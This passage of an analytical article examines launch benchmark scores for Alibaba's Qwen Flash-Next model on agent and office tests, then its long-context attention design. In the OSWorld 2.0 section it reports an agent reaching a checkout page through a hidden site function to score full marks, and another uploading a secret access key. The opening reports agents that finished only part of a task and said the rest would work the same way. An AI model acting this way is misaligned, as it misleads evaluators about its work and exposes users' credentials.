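Li and colleagues found similar lapses in other runs. Claude Sonnet 4 had to copy a project's tasks into Notion and entered 91 of 116. Grok-Code-Fast-1 had to analyse pop charts for each year of the 1940s, but it completed only 1940 and explained that the same steps would work for the other years.

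Alibaba used a revised version called Toolathlon Verified. Like the original, it has 108 tasks, according to LLM Reference's leaderboard page *Toolathlon*, which lists a top score of 78.4. In the original experiments, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 38.6% of the tasks. Flash-Next's 73.5% is hard to compare with that result because the revision may have changed the difficulty.

Flash-Next's score doesn't match a whole number of completed tasks (79 would be 73.1% and 80 would be 74.1%), so Alibaba must have averaged several runs. Its lead over Qwen3.7-Plus is too large to be due to chance. Its leads of 3.2 points over DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and 6.4 points over Qwen3.8-27B are less certain, since each gap has a standard error of up to about six points.

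The average is also a poor measure of consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 51.9% of the original tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 20.4% all three times. Alibaba gives neither figure for Flash-Next.

### Why ClawEval-MM produces two rankings

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 agent tasks, 101 of which involve images, documents or video. ClawEval-MM is almost certainly this group of 101. Alibaba's two scores for Claude Opus 4.6 are identical to the paper's, and every pass@3 score in Alibaba's row corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 101. Flash-Next passed 65 tasks at least once, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.7-Plus passed 58 each, and Opus passed 53.

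In 52 of the tasks, the agent works with video, for example by answering a question about a clip or finding a particular moment in it. Another 22 involve reading documents and charts. In the remaining 27, the agent writes code to produce something visual, such as a web page, an animation or an edited video.

The grader checks each attempt against a list of criteria, using a record of the agent's actions, logs from the services it used and the files it left behind. Fixed rules decide objective points, such as whether a file has the right contents. A language model judges the rest, such as how good an image looks. The results go into a formula:

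$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (\alpha\, s_{\text{completion}} + \beta\, s_{\text{robustness}})$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1. If the grader's rules detect a forbidden action, the safety term becomes zero, and so does the whole score. Robustness measures how well the agent recovers when the tester makes tools fail on purpose. Ye and colleagues caused no such failures in their main experiments, so the formula gave every attempt full marks for robustness. If Alibaba did the same, part of each average score is a fixed bonus unrelated to completed work.

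An attempt passes if it scores above 0.75. Pass@3 counts a task as passed if at least one of three attempts passes, while the average uses all three scores. Suppose one model scores 0.80, 0.40 and 0.30 on a task, and another scores 0.70 three times. The first model passes under Pass@3 with an average of 0.50, and the second fails with an average of 0.70.

Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B solved the same number of tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but Qwen3.7-Plus led by 3.2 points on the average score. It may pass tasks more consistently, or come closer to passing when it fails. Flash-Next beat Qwen3.7-Plus by seven tasks on pass@3, but by only 0.3 points on average.

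A third measure, the share of tasks passed in all three attempts, would help to explain these differences. Claw-Eval's leaderboard uses it, according to *Reward Engine* (2026), but Alibaba doesn't report it. In the original experiments, Opus 4.6 passed 52.5% of the multimodal tasks at least once but only 24.8% in all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had almost the same average score (50.9 and 50.4), yet Sonnet passed 23.8% every time and Gemini only 14.8%. Someone who can't check each result should therefore expect Flash-Next to be reliable on considerably fewer than 64.4% of such tasks.

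Flash-Next leads Opus by 11.9 points on pass@3, which would be 1.7 standard errors if the tasks were independent. Flash-Next is probably better on this test, but Alibaba seems to have copied the Opus scores from Ye and colleagues' paper, and its own runs may have used a different harness or settings. For example, Ye and colleagues set the temperature to 0, while Alibaba recommends 1.0 for Flash-Next in thinking mode.

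### AndroidWorld

AndroidWorld, which Google researchers released in 2024, tests whether an agent can operate a simulated phone. Its 116 tasks cover 20 Android apps and include everyday jobs such as adding a contact or recording an expense. At each step, the agent receives the current state of the screen and chooses an action, such as tapping, scrolling or typing. When it finishes, a program checks the phone's stored data to see, for instance, whether the new contact exists.

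The benchmark generates names, dates and other details at random, so memorizing one solution is of limited use. But the types of task stay the same and have been public for two years, so a developer could build similar exercises for training.

The Qwen scores are consistent with a single run of the 116 tasks per model, in which Flash-Next completed 98, Qwen3.8-27B completed 95 and Qwen3.7-Plus completed 94. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the test no longer separates these three models, which all do well on it.

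The 22.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is about four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the test conditions are a more plausible one. Some harnesses give the agent only a screenshot, while others add a list of the buttons and text fields with their positions, which makes it much easier to tap in the right place. The format of the actions can matter too. In the OSWorld 2.0 experiments described below, the testers let Claude models use Anthropic's own computer-control tool and had the other models write short pieces of code. Alibaba doesn't say how it connected Opus to the phone, or whether it ran Opus at all. Opus's score of 62.0 doesn't match a whole number of tasks (72 tasks would give 62.1%), so it may come from a different set-up.

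Flash-Next may well be better than Opus at operating a phone, but the size of any lead will remain uncertain until someone tests both models under the same documented conditions, ideally with the tools that suit each one.

### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 108 desktop computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first OSWorld. The agent sees screenshots, controls the mouse and keyboard, and can open a terminal and run code. The software ranges from office programs to video editors and engineering tools.

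The researchers also built or hosted 31 websites for email, banking, team chat and other services, so they could reset each site before a run and inspect it afterwards. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working and change the requirements. In others, the agent has to notice that information is missing and ask a simulated user for it.

One task is to file an expense claim for a trip to a conference and a talk at Stanford. The recorded run, apparently by Claude Opus 4.7, took 493 steps:

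- By step 9, the agent had scrolled through the travel policy, which lists an account code for each type of expense and the documents to attach.
- It then opened the inbox and collected receipts. One of them lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, so the agent had to pick out the right figure.
- At step 139, it opened an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which were not in the instructions or the emails.
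- At step 249, it filtered the bank account for travel and found two flights and two stays to compare with the receipts.
- At step 274, it ran a short program that put images of the evidence into three documents.
- It filled in five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim at step 492.

The claim earned a score of 0.76 out of 1. The agent got the location for a daily allowance wrong and left a few images out of the attachments. It managed the clicking, information search and programming, but submitted the form without catching these errors. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in many runs. Agents lost track of details over hundreds of steps and often skipped the final check. Every model they analysed spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

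### Full completion and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. The grader examines the final state of the computer and awards credit for each checkpoint the agent met. Most checks are ordinary programs, but a language model's judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. The expense claim would add 0.76 of a task to the partial score and nothing to the full-completion score.

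Flash-Next and Qwen3.8-27B each completed 21 of the 108 tasks, or 19.4%. Flash-Next has the higher partial score, 52.3 against 48.0, so the difference must come from tasks that the models did not finish. If $P$ is the partial score and $B$ the share of completed tasks, both as fractions, the average credit on an unfinished task is

$$\frac{P-B}{1-B}$$

This gives 0.41 for Flash-Next and 0.35 for Qwen3.8-27B. Flash-Next got somewhat further before it went wrong but didn't finish more tasks. With only 108 tasks, the 4.3-point gap in partial credit could also be due to chance.

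Most of Flash-Next's failures must be worse than the one in the expense claim and involve much more than one forgotten detail. Its partial score is 52.3, and it earned less than half the credit on the average unfinished task. Many small slips can also cause a low completion rate, but they would leave the partial score high. An agent that met each of 27 checkpoints with a probability of 94%, independently of the others, would complete only $0.94^{27}$, or about 19%, of its tasks, but its partial score would be 94.

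The full-completion score is the better guide for someone who wants to rely on the result without reviewing it. Partial credit is more useful if a person will review and finish the work, but it gives little indication of how long that takes. To correct the expense claim, a reviewer would first have to find the mistakes by comparing the form with the policy, the receipts and the attachments.

Completion rate and partial score can rank models differently. When making one tool call at a time, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of the tasks and had a partial score of 49.3. GPT-5.5, which made several calls per step, had a slightly higher partial score of 49.5 but completed only 13.0% of the tasks.

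An agent can earn full credit without working in an acceptable way. In a hotel-booking task, GPT-5.5 had trouble with a moving advertisement and unresponsive buttons. It searched the website's code, found a hidden function and used it to open the checkout page directly, which earned full marks. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks after uploading a project that contained a secret access key. A separate safety check caught the leak, but that check doesn't affect the main score. Alibaba's table doesn't include results from these checks.

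Graders can also reject good work. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 57 runs that the first OSWorld had marked as failures. In eight, the agent had found a valid solution that the grader didn't recognize, and in two the task was impossible, so 17.5% of the failure marks were wrong. They didn't review successful runs, so the audit doesn't show how many passes were undeserved. The error rate may be lower in OSWorld 2.0, whose developers had two people complete each task and looked for correct answers that the grader would reject. Some errors remain, though. In a visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified that the applicant's funds were too low and requested a new certificate, but it lost credit because the grader compared answers incorrectly.

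The improvement over Qwen3.7-Plus, from 3 completed tasks to 21, is too large to be due to luck or a few grading errors. But Alibaba's scores for the older model match those of Yuan and colleagues, who ran it with thinking turned off. Thinking is on by default in Flash-Next, and if Alibaba left it on, some of the improvement comes from the extra thinking rather than from a better model.

In the original results, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in its best configuration, so Flash-Next's 19.4% would put it almost level with a much more expensive closed model. The comparison is rough, because Yuan and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only within the same release of the benchmark, as fixes to tasks and websites can change them. They used the release of 24 June 2026 with a limit of 500 steps, and Alibaba gives neither the release nor the step limit for its own runs. The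 tasks are also public, and one of the project's advisers works at Qwen. There is no evidence that Alibaba trained on the tasks, but an independent run on new ones would be more convincing.

Flash-Next's 21 successes are probably concentrated among the shorter tasks. The four models in the original analysis by task length completed between 8% and 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but none of the 17 longest, which take more than about two and three-quarter hours.

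### RecreationBench

Alibaba built RecreationBench and scored its own models on it. The model card describes it as a long task that tests "hybrid-agent" abilities by having an agent recreate an application on Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android or the web. "Hybrid-agent" probably means that the agent operates the original application through its screen and writes code for the copy.

Flash-Next scores 49.9, Qwen3.8-27B 47.1 and Qwen3.7-Plus 30.2. The card doesn't give the number of tasks, the grading method or an example, so it is unclear whether 49.9 means Flash-Next recreated about half of the applications or its copies earned about half of the available credit. Without the number of tasks, we also can't estimate the standard error of the 2.8-point lead over Qwen3.8-27B.

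Because Flash-Next's weights are public, outsiders can test it on similar work. They can also compare the ranking with results on public tests. On Vision2Web, where the agent builds websites from pictures, Flash-Next leads Qwen3.8-27B by 1.1 points and Qwen3.7-Plus by 21.9. Its leads on RecreationBench are similar, at 2.8 and 19.7 points, which makes the ranking of the three models believable.

Outsiders would need Alibaba's tasks and grader to check the RecreationBench score. They would also need to know whether Alibaba trained its models on similar tasks, a particular concern when the same company develops both the model and the test. Alibaba lists only its own models, so the results don't show how Flash-Next compares with competitors.

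## Office and professional work

An office task in these tests asks the agent to produce a document or data file that someone else could use. The agent receives a written assignment and usually a folder of files, such as spreadsheets, PDFs and scanned forms. A program or a language model checks the finished work, for instance a memo and a workbook, against a rubric or a reference solution. These jobs are long, and the 100 tasks in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, a benchmark for office software, take a person 2.32 hours on average.

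Alibaba's launch tables include three tests of office and professional work. The third, Agents' Last Exam, also covers engineering, medicine and the arts.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Flash-Next | Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWorkBench | Not given | 73.9 | 68.2 | 45.1 | 70.7 | 65.1 |
| JobBench | 65 | 55.7 | 36.6 | 41.3 | 33.4 | 27.6 |
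| Agents' Last Exam (tasks passed, %) | 152 | 24.3 | – | 25.2 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam (average score) | 152 | 51.2 | – | – | 42.9 | 33.6 |

The scores come from the model card that Unsloth reproduces, and the task counts come from the papers on the two public benchmarks. The JobBench count is for its main set, which Alibaba probably used. The card doesn't list the harness, grader or time limit for any of the three tests.

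### CoWorkBench

Alibaba built CoWorkBench itself. The card describes it as a test of long office and productivity tasks in computer science, finance, law, medicine and other fields. As with RecreationBench, the card gives no sample task, task count or grading method, so it is unclear exactly what the score of 73.9 means.

The leads over Qwen3.8-27B (3.2 points) and Opus 4.6 (5.7 points) may be due to chance. If CoWorkBench had 100 tasks, each gap would have a standard error of up to about six points. The 28.8-point lead over DeepSeek is less likely to be due to chance, since it would be more than two standard errors even with only 22 tasks.

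Alibaba had already reported a CoWorkBench score for the earlier Qwen3.7 Max, listed as 67.2 on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. The Qwen team therefore probably had access to CoWorkBench while it developed Flash-Next. If the team compared several versions of the model and kept the ones that did well on CoWorkBench, the final score would somewhat overstate the model's ability, even if the team never trained on the test's tasks.

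### JobBench

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated which of their duties they would like AI to take over. It has 65 main tasks and 65 easier ones, drawn from 35 occupations, including bookkeepers, lawyers, reporters and civil engineers. Each task comes with 3.9 files on average. In the main set, about half of the files are real public records and the rest are synthetic. The files may contradict one another, and some of the evidence is only available on the web. The agent has 60 minutes.

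Each task has a rubric made up of several checks, and each check has a weight and a list of criteria. The agent earns the weight only if it meets every criterion in the check. The score for a task is

$$s=\frac{\sum_r w_r z_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $w_r$ is the weight of check $r$, and $z_r$ is 1 if the agent meets all of its criteria and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Flash-Next's 55.7 therefore means that it earned a little over half of the available points on an average task. It could have done so without completing a single task perfectly.

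A language model does the grading. Li and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast, which cost about $2 for a full run, and compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, which cost around $40. The two judges' overall scores differed by at most 0.7 points, but the judges could still disagree on individual checks or make the same mistakes.

### One JobBench task and its rubric

In one task from the main set, the agent plays a senior data-entry clerk at a trading company just before an audit. It has to compare 30 sales orders across three sources: an export from the sales team's customer database, records in the company's central business software (its ERP system), and scans of handwritten forms for the first ten orders. The agent should trust the forms first, then the customer database, then the ERP system. It has to deliver an error log, a corrected list of orders, an audit report and a completed compliance checklist.

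For the second order, the ERP system has a total of $6,794.25. The form and the customer database show 75 units at $89.99, which comes to $6,749.25. The rubric awards 10 points for this error if the log meets four criteria:

- It gives the wrong total and the correct one.
- It classifies the mistake as a calculation error and attributes it to the ERP system.
- It records $6,749.25 as the corrected value.
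- It shows the multiplication and the $45.00 difference.

An agent that finds and corrects the error but leaves out the multiplication can lose all 10 points. The full rubric has 12 checks worth 92 points, so losing those 10 would lower a score of 100% to 89.1%.

An agent can lose points twice for the same mistake. One check requires the audit report to state the share of orders without errors, which is 13 of 30, or 43.3%, based on finding all 17 faulty orders. If the agent misses the typo "Canda" for "Canada" in the ERP system's record of the tenth order, it loses 6 points for the missing entry. It may also lose the 10 points for the audit figure, because the typo is that order's only listed error.

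The rubric labels similar errors inconsistently. The wrong total in the second order looks like a swap of two digits, 49 and 94, but the rubric requires the label "Calculation". It labels a price of $5.05 instead of $5.50 a "Typo", but $108 instead of $180 a "Transposition". An agent that labelled every digit swap a transposition could lose 20 of the 92 points, unless the judge accepted its labels as equivalent.

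The rubric is also too lenient in places. The agent's instructions include flagging orders from customers who aren't on the company's register, but no check covers the two such orders. No check covers the corrected list of orders either, so an agent could leave out that file and still get full marks.

### The JobBench lead over Claude Opus 4.6

Launch coverage in 凤凰网 highlighted a lead of nearly 20 points (19.1 exactly) over Opus 4.6 on JobBench. With 65 tasks, that lead is at least 2.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

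The test conditions may have differed, though. Alibaba probably copied its score of 36.6 for Opus from Li and colleagues, who measured the same score using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, as the harness. Opus scored almost the same in Claude Code, at 36.7, but the harness mattered more for other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 36.9 in Claude Code and 30.6 in OpenClaw. Flash-Next may have run in a harness that suited it well.

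Flash-Next also scored 9.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, the best of the 36 combinations of model and harness in the original experiments. Part of that may be real progress, since the paper appeared in May 2026 and Flash-Next in August. But Alibaba doesn't state whether it used only the main set. In the original experiments, scores on the easy set were 26 to 31 points higher, so averaging the two sets would add roughly 13 to 15 points. The tasks are also public, and the paper prints four of them with their rubrics, so an agent with web access could find them during a run. There is no evidence that Alibaba included the easy set or that an agent looked up the tasks, but Alibaba could rule out both by publishing the agents' logs.

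The 22.3-point lead over Qwen3.8-27B is easier to trust because Alibaba presumably tested its own models in the same way.

### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, collected from professionals who had already done the work themselves, often over days or weeks. About 150 tasks are public, and the researchers keep the rest private so developers can't train on them. The agent works on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use and has up to five hours.

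Only some of the tasks are office work, such as extracting figures from company filings. In others, the agent simulates plastic flowing into a mould, lays out a circuit board or turns a recording of an orchestra into sheet music.

Ordinary programs grade 93.2% of the task types by comparing the agent's files with a reference solution or testing whether they work. A language model grades the rest, mostly visual work, by answering narrow yes-or-no questions. Most graders first apply a strict entry condition. In the orchestra task, the agent had to deliver a printable score, a MIDI file (a digital record of the notes) and a screenshot. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file, but the grader couldn't confirm the other two, so it gave a zero and didn't check the notes.

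An agent that meets the entry condition can earn partial credit, but it passes the task only if it gets full credit. In a radiology task, Opus 4.7 had to examine nine chest X-rays and decide which of two readers had marked each one better. It submitted all the required tables in the right format but studied only a few of the images in detail, and scored 0.333 out of 1.

Flash-Next's pass rate of 24.3% is consistent with passing 37 of the 152 tasks in the public results in a single run. The other Qwen models' scores are also consistent with single runs, with 31 passes for Qwen3.8-27B and 20 for Qwen3.7-Plus. Flash-Next's six-task lead over Qwen3.8-27B could be due to chance. If the average score of 51.2 covers the same tasks, Flash-Next earned about 36% of the credit on the tasks it didn't pass. One missing file can reduce a score to zero, so some of that work may have been closer to finished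 than this percentage suggests.

In the original results from June 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 24.0%, using OpenAI's Codex harness. Opus 4.6, for which Alibaba gives no score, passed 14.1% in OpenClaw. Flash-Next would therefore be level with the best configuration of two months earlier, although it may have used a different harness.

The overall rate averages over tasks of very different difficulty. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks and none of the 38 hardest. Flash-Next probably also passed mostly easier tasks.

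### Why DeepSeek trails on one test and leads on another

DeepSeek leads by 0.9 points on Agents' Last Exam, but the gap has a standard error of up to five points, so the two models are effectively tied. DeepSeek's score of 45.1 on CoWorkBench, the lowest of the five models, is more puzzling.

DeepSeek usually scores well above Qwen3.7-Plus. It leads by 13.7 points on JobBench, 12.0 on Agents' Last Exam and 19.7 on the tool-use test Toolathlon Verified, but trails by 20 points on CoWorkBench. It also leads Opus 4.6 by 4.7 points on JobBench but trails it by 23.1 on CoWorkBench. The mix of tasks, the harness and Alibaba's training could each have contributed to these reversals.

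DeepSeek V4 may trail Flash-Next on CoWorkBench because many of the tasks include images. According to Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 can't take images as input, so they gave it a second model to look at the screen. That would also explain why it is missing from Alibaba's table of image and video tests. If CoWorkBench includes scanned contracts, charts or slides, and Alibaba provided no such helper, DeepSeek would fail tasks that the other four models can do. For images to explain the whole gap, about 39% of the tasks would have to depend on them, assuming that DeepSeek failed all of those and matched Flash-Next on the rest. That share is high but possible for office work. DeepSeek does much better on JobBench, where only 10 of the 502 files are PNG images, which is consistent with this explanation.

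The fields each benchmark covers could also help explain why DeepSeek ties with Flash-Next on Agents' Last Exam but trails it by 14.4 points on JobBench. Agents' Last Exam includes a lot of computing and engineering, where strong programming helps, while JobBench consists mostly of work with documents. The gap might be even wider on a test made up entirely of office documents.

CoWorkBench is Alibaba's own test, so Alibaba must have chosen the harness. For Agents' Last Exam, it may have copied DeepSeek's result from elsewhere, since the average score is missing and the pass rate of 25.2% doesn't match a whole number of passes in 152 tasks (38 would be 25.0% and 39 would be 25.7%). DeepSeek may therefore have had a harness that suited it on Agents' Last Exam and an unfamiliar one on CoWorkBench.

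Ordinary differences between harnesses, however, are too small to explain a gap of 28.8 points. On Agents' Last Exam, the choice of harness changed GPT-5.5's pass rate by up to 4.9 points and Opus 4.7's by up to 7.2. On JobBench, GPT-5.2 scored between 27.6 and 34.3 across three harnesses. To cause the larger gap, a harness would need a more serious fault, such as often failing to read DeepSeek's tool calls. Any such fault didn't affect every outside model, since Opus did well on CoWorkBench.

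Alibaba has access to CoWorkBench and is working on an office product, so it probably trained the Qwen models on similar tasks. Qwen3.7-Plus is 9.0 points behind Opus on JobBench but only 3.1 behind on CoWorkBench, as one would expect from such training. This doesn't require cheating, since a company that trains its model for its customers' work and then tests it on similar work will get a high score. That score may be a fair guide for those customers. But such training can't explain why DeepSeek is so far behind Opus, which presumably wasn't trained this way.

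DeepSeek's lack of image support seems the most likely main cause of the CoWorkBench gap, perhaps along with a poorly matched harness, and training probably added some points to the Qwen scores. Alibaba could test this by rerunning DeepSeek with an image-reading helper and reporting separate results for tasks with and without images. Until then, the gap is weak evidence that Flash-Next is better at office work in general. JobBench is better evidence of a lead over DeepSeek, and independent tests such as GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase avoid the problem of a company grading its own model.

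### Joint tuning and the 95% claim

Alibaba put the hosted Flash into its office assistant, Qianwen Office (千问办公), on launch day. The Chinese outlet 紫牛新闻 (2026) reports in *全新架构，极致性价比！阿里千问Qwen3.8-Flash发布并开源* that the Qwen and Qianwen Office teams optimised the model and its harness together, which further improved the model's abilities as an agent. The article gives no measurement of the improvement.

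In joint tuning, developers can train the model on the product's exact tools and instructions, and they can rewrite those tools and instructions where the model tends to go wrong. Someone who downloads Flash-Next and runs it in another harness gets only the benefits that carry over, so the office product could perform better than the open model does elsewhere. Joint tuning could also have raised the CoWorkBench score if Alibaba ran the test in the product's harness, but the model card doesn't specify the harness.

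According to the same article, Qianwen Office's "standard mode", which has Flash built in, can complete 95% of everyday office tasks. The claim is about a product with its own tools and harness, so it doesn't apply to Flash-Next alone. The article doesn't mention a test, a sample of tasks, a definition of "everyday" or a standard for completion. Nothing in Alibaba's benchmark tables supports the figure either.

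Flash-Next passes 24.3% of Agents' Last Exam and earns 55.7% of the points on JobBench. These results don't disprove the claim that the standard mode can handle 95% of "everyday tasks", because the benchmark tasks are much harder than most office work. The claim is plausible if "everyday tasks" means summarizing an email or reformatting a table. It could also mean something weaker, for example that 95% of users' requests are of a kind the standard mode can handle, whether or not the result is right.

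Even if the claim is literally true, someone who delegates 20 tasks a day should expect about one failure a day and would have to find it. In work like the JobBench order task, that failure could be a wrong digit in a finished spreadsheet, which is easy to miss.

Alibaba could test the claim without much difficulty on a random sample of real requests, used with permission from users. People who don't work on the product would judge the results against a fixed standard. If the true rate is 95%, a sample of 475 tasks would give a standard error of one percentage point, small enough to clearly distinguish a 95% rate from 90%.

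## Long-context results

A long agent run can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens with command output, web pages and documents, and the model has to find the relevant parts again at each step. In an ordinary language model, this takes more computation as the text grows because of attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and mixes their values, giving more weight to closer matches. Doubling the length of a text therefore doubles the work for the last token and quadruples it for the whole text. The model also has to keep all the keys and values in memory.

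Flash-Next avoids most of the overhead of processing long text. Of its 48 layers, 36 compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size, and the other 12 search the text and read only a small part of it. In Qwen's own tests, this design works well up to about 256K tokens. Beyond that, the score on one of two retrieval tests drops by more than half.

### Gated DeltaNet

The 36 compressing layers use a method called Gated DeltaNet (GDN). Each layer has 48 units, called heads, and each head keeps a grid of 128 by 128 numbers as its memory. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives the update at token $t$, which in a single line is

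$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t\left(v_t-\alpha_t S_{t-1}^{\top}k_t\right)^{\top}$$

Here $S$ is the memory, $k_t$ the token's key and $v_t$ its value. The head first fades the old memory by multiplying it by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. It then looks up what the faded memory holds under $k_t$, subtracts that from $v_t$ and writes the difference with a strength $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1. The model computes both factors from the text, so it can fade the memory quickly at some points and hardly at all at others.

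Suppose a log file gives a server's port as 8080 and later as 9090, and the two lines produce nearly the same key. With $\beta_t$ close to 1, GDN replaces the old value with the new one. If the head only added each value to its memory, a later lookup would return a blend of the two.

The memory in GDN layers doesn't grow with the text, so it can't keep everything. With keys of 128 numbers, each head can store at most 128 fully independent associations, and in a long text new entries inevitably disturb old ones. GDN layers therefore retain the gist and recent state of a text well, but are unreliable for quoting one line from 200,000 tokens earlier.

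Qwen compared three small models, each with 25 billion parameters, before settling on this mix. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer, with either GDN or a sliding window of 128 tokens in the rest. The GDN model averaged 53.8 on nine benchmarks, against 51.2 for the sliding-window model and 49.9 for full attention. The benchmarks tested knowledge, mathematics and code, so the results support GDN as a general design but don't measure retrieval from long texts.

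### Qwen Sparse Attention

The other 12 layers use Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA), which has a small extra component called an indexer to choose what each layer reads. For each new token, the process has four steps:

1. The indexer divides the earlier text into blocks of four tokens and averages the four index keys in each block into one.
2. It computes four index queries for the current token and uses them to score every complete block.
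3. It selects the 512 blocks with the highest scores, which contain 2,048 tokens, and adds any tokens from the last, unfinished block.
4. The layer performs ordinary attention over the selected tokens.

The score of block $b$ for the token at position $i$ is

$$I_{ib}=\sum_{h=1}^{4}\max\left(0,\; q_i^h\cdot \bar{k}_b\right)$$

where $q_i^h$ is the index query from head $h$ and $\bar{k}_b$ is the block's averaged key, after normalization and the addition of position information. A larger product means a closer match. If the four products for a block are 2.0, 0.5, −1.5 and −3.0, the score is 2.5, because negative products count as zero. A block that matches one query well can thus rank highly even if it matches the others badly.

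The layer uses the averaged keys only to search for tokens. LMSYS explains that in the last step it uses the original keys and values of the selected tokens, up to a maximum of 2,051 tokens. Each of the 12 layers makes a new selection for each token. A model that generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers can use different passages for each of those tokens, so the limit of about 2,000 tokens doesn't apply to the answer as a whole.

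DeepSeek uses a similar method that selects single tokens. Raschka points out in *Qwen Sparse Attention* that, with the same budget, DeepSeek's method can pick 2,048 separate places, while QSA can pick at most 512. QSA's averaging could also hide one important token among three irrelevant ones. In exchange, its indexer has only a quarter as many keys to score.

Qwen tested this trade-off on a 35-billion-parameter model. QSA matched full attention on the retrieval test RULER even with the indexer's running time cut to a quarter. An alternative in which two neighbouring attention layers shared one selection only halved the running time, and it still did worse than full attention.

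The indexer has to learn which blocks matter. Qwen switched to QSA during continued pre-training, a late stage of training on general text. It first trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps, on about 2 billion tokens, to predict where full attention would be concentrated. It then trained the indexer and the rest of the model together for 8,000 steps on roughly 200 billion tokens. In the smaller model, attaching a newly trained indexer without the second stage clearly lowered the RULER score. All training sequences were 256K tokens long, so at a million tokens the indexer has to rank four times as many blocks as it did in this training.

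### The count for a million tokens

In a single layer of Flash-Next, full attention for the last token of a one-million-token input would take about 12.3 billion multiplications. Each of the 24 query heads would compare the token with a million keys of 256 numbers each, then compute a weighted sum of a million values of the same size.

QSA's indexer scores 250,000 blocks with four heads and keys of 128 numbers, which takes 128 million multiplications. It keeps 512 blocks, or 0.2% of the text. Attention over the 2,048 tokens in those blocks takes another 25 million multiplications. The total is about 153 million, one-eightieth of what full attention would take.

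The indexer now accounts for 84% of the remaining computation, and the work it does still grows with the length of the text. Over a whole input, it computes a quarter as many scores as full attention, but the number still grows with the square of the length. An indexer of the same size that scored single tokens would need 512 million multiplications instead of 128 million.

The model has to keep all the original keys and values because any block might become relevant later, so QSA doesn't reduce the memory that its layers need. The model saves memory by having only 12 QSA layers. Each stores 1,024 numbers per token, so a million tokens take up 12.3 billion numbers across the 12 layers, or about 25 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing the same amount per layer in all 48 layers would take 98 gigabytes. The 36 GDN layers need only 28 million numbers for their grids, however long the text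 is.

### Finding planted items: RULER and MRCR

Qwen tested retrieval with two public benchmarks. Both use artificial texts, so testers can produce an input of any length with a known answer.

RULER is a collection of mostly simple tasks. In many of them, the tester hides a fact, such as a number paired with a certain word, in a long stretch of unrelated text and asks for it at the end. In others, the model has to follow a chain of variables that refer to each other or find the most common words.

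MRCR, which OpenAI released in April 2025, uses a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing. In the 8-needle version, eight of the requests are identical, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and each gets a different response. The model then has to reproduce one of those responses, say the sixth. Because all eight poems share a subject, it has to keep track of their order to find the right one. The standard grader measures how closely the output matches the correct text, from 0 to 1, so a score of 40 means an average match of 0.4, not that the model got 40% of the conversations right.

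*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports these scores for Flash-Next with QSA and for a version that kept full attention in the same 12 layers:

| Test | Input length (tokens) | Full attention | QSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | Up to 128K | 99.84 | 99.89 |
| RULER | 128K–256K | 99.81 | 99.62 |
| RULER | 256K–512K | 97.65 | 98.95 |
| RULER | 512K–1M | 90.08 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 8 needles | 128K | 97.14 | 95.98 |
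| MRCR, 8 needles | 256K | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 8 needles | 512K | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| MRCR, 8 needles | 1M | 20.71 | 26.44 |

QSA lowers the score on either test by at most 1.2 points at lengths up to 256K tokens. Beyond that, its RULER score falls by only 6.6 points by the longest range, but its MRCR score falls by 52.5 points between 256K and 512K. On MRCR, a model that found all eight poems and picked one at random would be right one time in eight, and its wrong picks would earn a little credit for words they share with the right poem. QSA's MRCR score of 26.44 at a million tokens may not be far above what such a model would get.

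The drop is much too large to be due to chance. With 100 conversations at each length, it would be more than nine standard errors. QSA's 9.9-point lead over full attention at 512K is less certain. It would be about 1.5 standard errors if the two versions had been tested on unrelated conversations.

Qwen doesn't say which checkpoint (saved version of the model) it used for this comparison. It was most likely one from the end of continued pre-training, because Qwen trained versions with and without QSA side by side at that stage. That would make it a base model, without the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions and act as an agent. It may not be the final base model, which scores 6.5 points higher on the coding test EvalPlus than the QSA version does in a companion table. The retrieval scores are therefore good evidence about the architecture, but the model users download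 could do better or worse.

### Why the score drops after 256K

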